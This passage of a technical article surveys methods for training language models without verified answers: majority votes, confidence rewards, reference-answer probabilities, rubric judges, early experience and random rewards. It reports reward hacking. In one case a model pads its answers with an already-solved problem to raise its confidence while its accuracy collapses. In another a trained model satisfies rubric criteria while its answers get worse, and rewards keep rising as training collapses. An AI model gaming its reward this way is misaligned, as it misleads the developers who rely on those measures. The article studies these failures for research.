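On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with votes did nearly as well as training it on the test questions with the true answers.

The result on AIME is puzzling because only 37% of the labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the rewards were still correct. When a label was wrong, the model's other wrong answers were so varied that most didn't match it, so they correctly received a reward of zero.

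But this model got only about 13% of the answers right before training. Giving every answer a reward of zero would have been correct about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it. When the label is wrong, every answer that receives a reward of 1 is also wrong, and GRPO makes those answers more likely. A simpler explanation is that the vote was right on 37% of the questions and the model learned to give the winning answer almost every time, which alone would raise its accuracy from 13% to about 37%.

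### Rewarding confidence

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, doesn't compare answers with each other at all. It rewards the model for being confident as it writes. For an answer of n tokens, the reward is

self-certainty = −(1/(n|V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(|V| × pᵢ(j)),

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pᵢ(j) is the probability that the model gives token j at position i. The measure is zero when the model considers every token equally likely, and it rises as the probabilities become more uneven. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. It makes no difference which of the two tokens is correct.

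Rewarding a model's confidence can work only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models are less confident on unfamiliar questions, and found that their trained model's correct answers had higher self-certainty on average than its wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems without using the answers, and compared it with one version trained on the true answers and another trained on votes. GSM8K contains school word problems, and the last two tests involve computer code.

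| Test | Untrained | True answers | Vote | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, models rewarded for confidence scored within 2.4 to 3.4 points of those rewarded for matching the true answers. They did better on code, although they had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding the whole text, instead of just the final answer, encourages the model to explain its reasoning before it writes the program.

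Training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%. Much of this gain probably came from learning to respond properly, since the untrained version mostly answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

A model can also raise its confidence without improving its answers. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to measure confidence, the trained model learned after about 100 steps to end its answers with an extra problem that it had already solved. Its answers grew much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Measuring confidence with the current version of the model prevented this in their runs. Gupta and Joshi report that those runs lasted about 150 steps, and that training with the same reward collapsed in longer runs by other researchers.

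### Reference answers without a checker

In medicine or law, a developer may have a good written answer but no program that can recognise a different correct one. Gupta and Joshi describe two methods for this case, VeriFree and RLPR. VeriFree lets the model reason about the question x, producing some text z, and then uses as the reward the probability that the model gives to the reference answer y∗:

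r = π(y∗ | x, z).

If only one wording is correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward that an exact-match checker would give after the same reasoning. Suppose the reference is "1/2", and after reasoning the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "1/2", 0.3 to "0.5" and 0.1 to "2". An exact-match checker would accept 60% of the model's answers, and VeriFree gives a reward of 0.6 every time. Both rewards are too low, because "0.5" is also correct and the model is therefore right 90% of the time. Adding equivalent answers to the reference helped VeriFree only slightly.

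Long answers are also a problem because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. RLPR uses the average instead, which is 0.9. On general questions, its reward ranked answers that people judged correct above incorrect ones about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model used as a verifier. Correct answers worded differently from the reference answer still score too low. The developer no longer needs a checker but still has to collect a reference answer for every question.

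### Rubrics scored by another model

A rubric replaces the reference answer with a list of criteria. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and a simple version of the reward is

r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give 5 points for advising the patient to seek urgent care, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores 7/10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly credits the answer with listing warning signs as well, it scores 1, and adding them would not raise the score.

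Such mistakes can become more common during training. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge scored answers to medical questions. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model met more of the criteria but gave worse answers overall, so the rubric must have left out things that mattered. A more accurate judge can't correct this weakness, which hand-written driving rewards share.

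Someone also has to know enough to write the rubric. In another study, a model scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, when it was trained on rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9 when the rubric writers had reference answers.

### Learning from what happens next

Zhang and colleagues use no reward in the main stage of training. They start from expert demonstrations of tasks such as shopping on a website. At each state in a demonstration, the model proposes several actions that differ from the expert's, tries them, and records what happens. A wrong date in a booking form, for example, might lead to an error message.

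They use these records in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the next state s′ from the state s and action a, by minimising

L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a).

It then trains on the expert's actions in the usual way. In *self-reflection*, the model sees the results of the expert's action and of its own, and writes an explanation c of why the expert's was better. It then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action a∗, by minimising

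L = −Σ log p(c, a∗ | s).

If the shopper has a budget of $20, the explanation might be that the $30 shirt is the right colour but too expensive.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on eight benchmarks, and both methods beat plain imitation every time. These are some of the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Imitation only | Predicting next states | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
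| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| General web tasks (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The benefit seems to come from the observed results. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying alternatives, its success in online shopping fell from 47.3% to 25.0%, perhaps because it learned from explanations it had made up. On three benchmarks that have a reward, models trained with either method still outperformed models trained by imitation after the same amount of further reinforcement learning.

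The demonstrations still define the task. In the two-room world, an agent could learn by this method where both doors lead, but it would prefer room L only because the expert went there. The method does need fewer demonstrations than imitation. In online shopping, it did better with one eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them. But the agent has to try wrong actions from the expert's states, which is fine in a simulated shop but could be expensive on a real booking site.

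### Random rewards that also raise scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that should have been useless, changing only the reward between runs, and measured the improvement on MATH-500. Their paper, *Spurious Rewards*, casts doubt on many reported gains.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
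| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewards based on the true answers. A 20-point gain for this model on this test is therefore no evidence that a reward carries information about correctness.

The effect rarely appeared in other model families. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the useless rewards. The effect also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended. Rewards based on true answers had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

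Random rewards should have no average effect, because they raise each answer's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which GRPO uses to ignore updates once a token's probability has moved too far. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, but it can fall below the lower limit of 0.72. Below that point, GRPO ignores updates that would lower the probability further but still accepts those that would raise it. Clipping therefore tends to preserve what the model already does often.

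Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code to work through a problem, although it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. But the increase in code use can't explain all of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. At those accuracies, a model that used code in every answer would gain only 11.5 points.

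Other researchers dispute the role of clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper finds the clipping bias too small to carry a learning signal and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training triggers recall of memorised answers. There is good reason to suspect memorisation, because when researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them correctly, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

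*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The prompt can therefore influence what a model learns even when neither the question nor the reward contains anything useful.

### New abilities or more consistent answers

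Prompts also affect the untrained model's score, and a low starting score can make the gain from training look larger than it is. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.5% on MATH-500 in Zuo and colleagues' measurements but 4.8% in the experiment with reversed rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao and colleagues, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

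Early experience holds up fairly well against these objections, because two of the three models it was tested on are Llamas and it was compared with a model that had already learned the task format by imitation. The case for voting is weaker. Zuo and colleagues found gains on Llama and Mistral models, but when Shao and colleagues tested the method on a range of models, it often failed outside the Qwen family.

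Training on a model's own votes or confidence adds no outside information about which answers are right, so it might only make the model give its preferred answer more often. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.6 on 70% of a test's two-choice questions and with probability 0.4 on the rest. If training makes it always give its preferred answer, its average score rises from 54% to 70%, but the chance that five attempts at one of the harder questions include a right answer falls from 92% to zero.

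Something similar happens in practice. In one study of majority voting, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while their average scores stayed level or rose. A user who asks each question once may still prefer the trained model, but a developer who plans to train it further with a real verifier might not, because GRPO can't reward a right answer that the model never gives.

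The best evidence that voting does more than this comes from Zuo and colleagues' tests on the AMC, another school competition. After training, a small Qwen model scored more than 20 points higher than it had with majority voting before training. It could not have done so just by learning to give its preferred answer to each question separately. The model may have learned something on one question that helped with others, but it may also have learned to finish its answers. Before training, the same model got only 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 right, lower than at any other difficulty level except the hardest (22.3%). Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens out of a permitted 3,072, which suggests that it failed many of them by rambling until it ran out of space. After training, its answers to these problems averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right.

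The lack of outside information matters more as training gets longer. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which every reward that a model generated for itself eventually led to collapse when training used a large set of problems. Even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, but a developer without an answer key would have seen only that the model's reward kept rising.

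A small amount of checking prevents much of this. When a model received a reward only after a formal proof checker confirmed the majority answer, average scores on nine benchmarks were close to those from training on true answers (35.40 versus 35.56 for one model). In another study, labelling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random.
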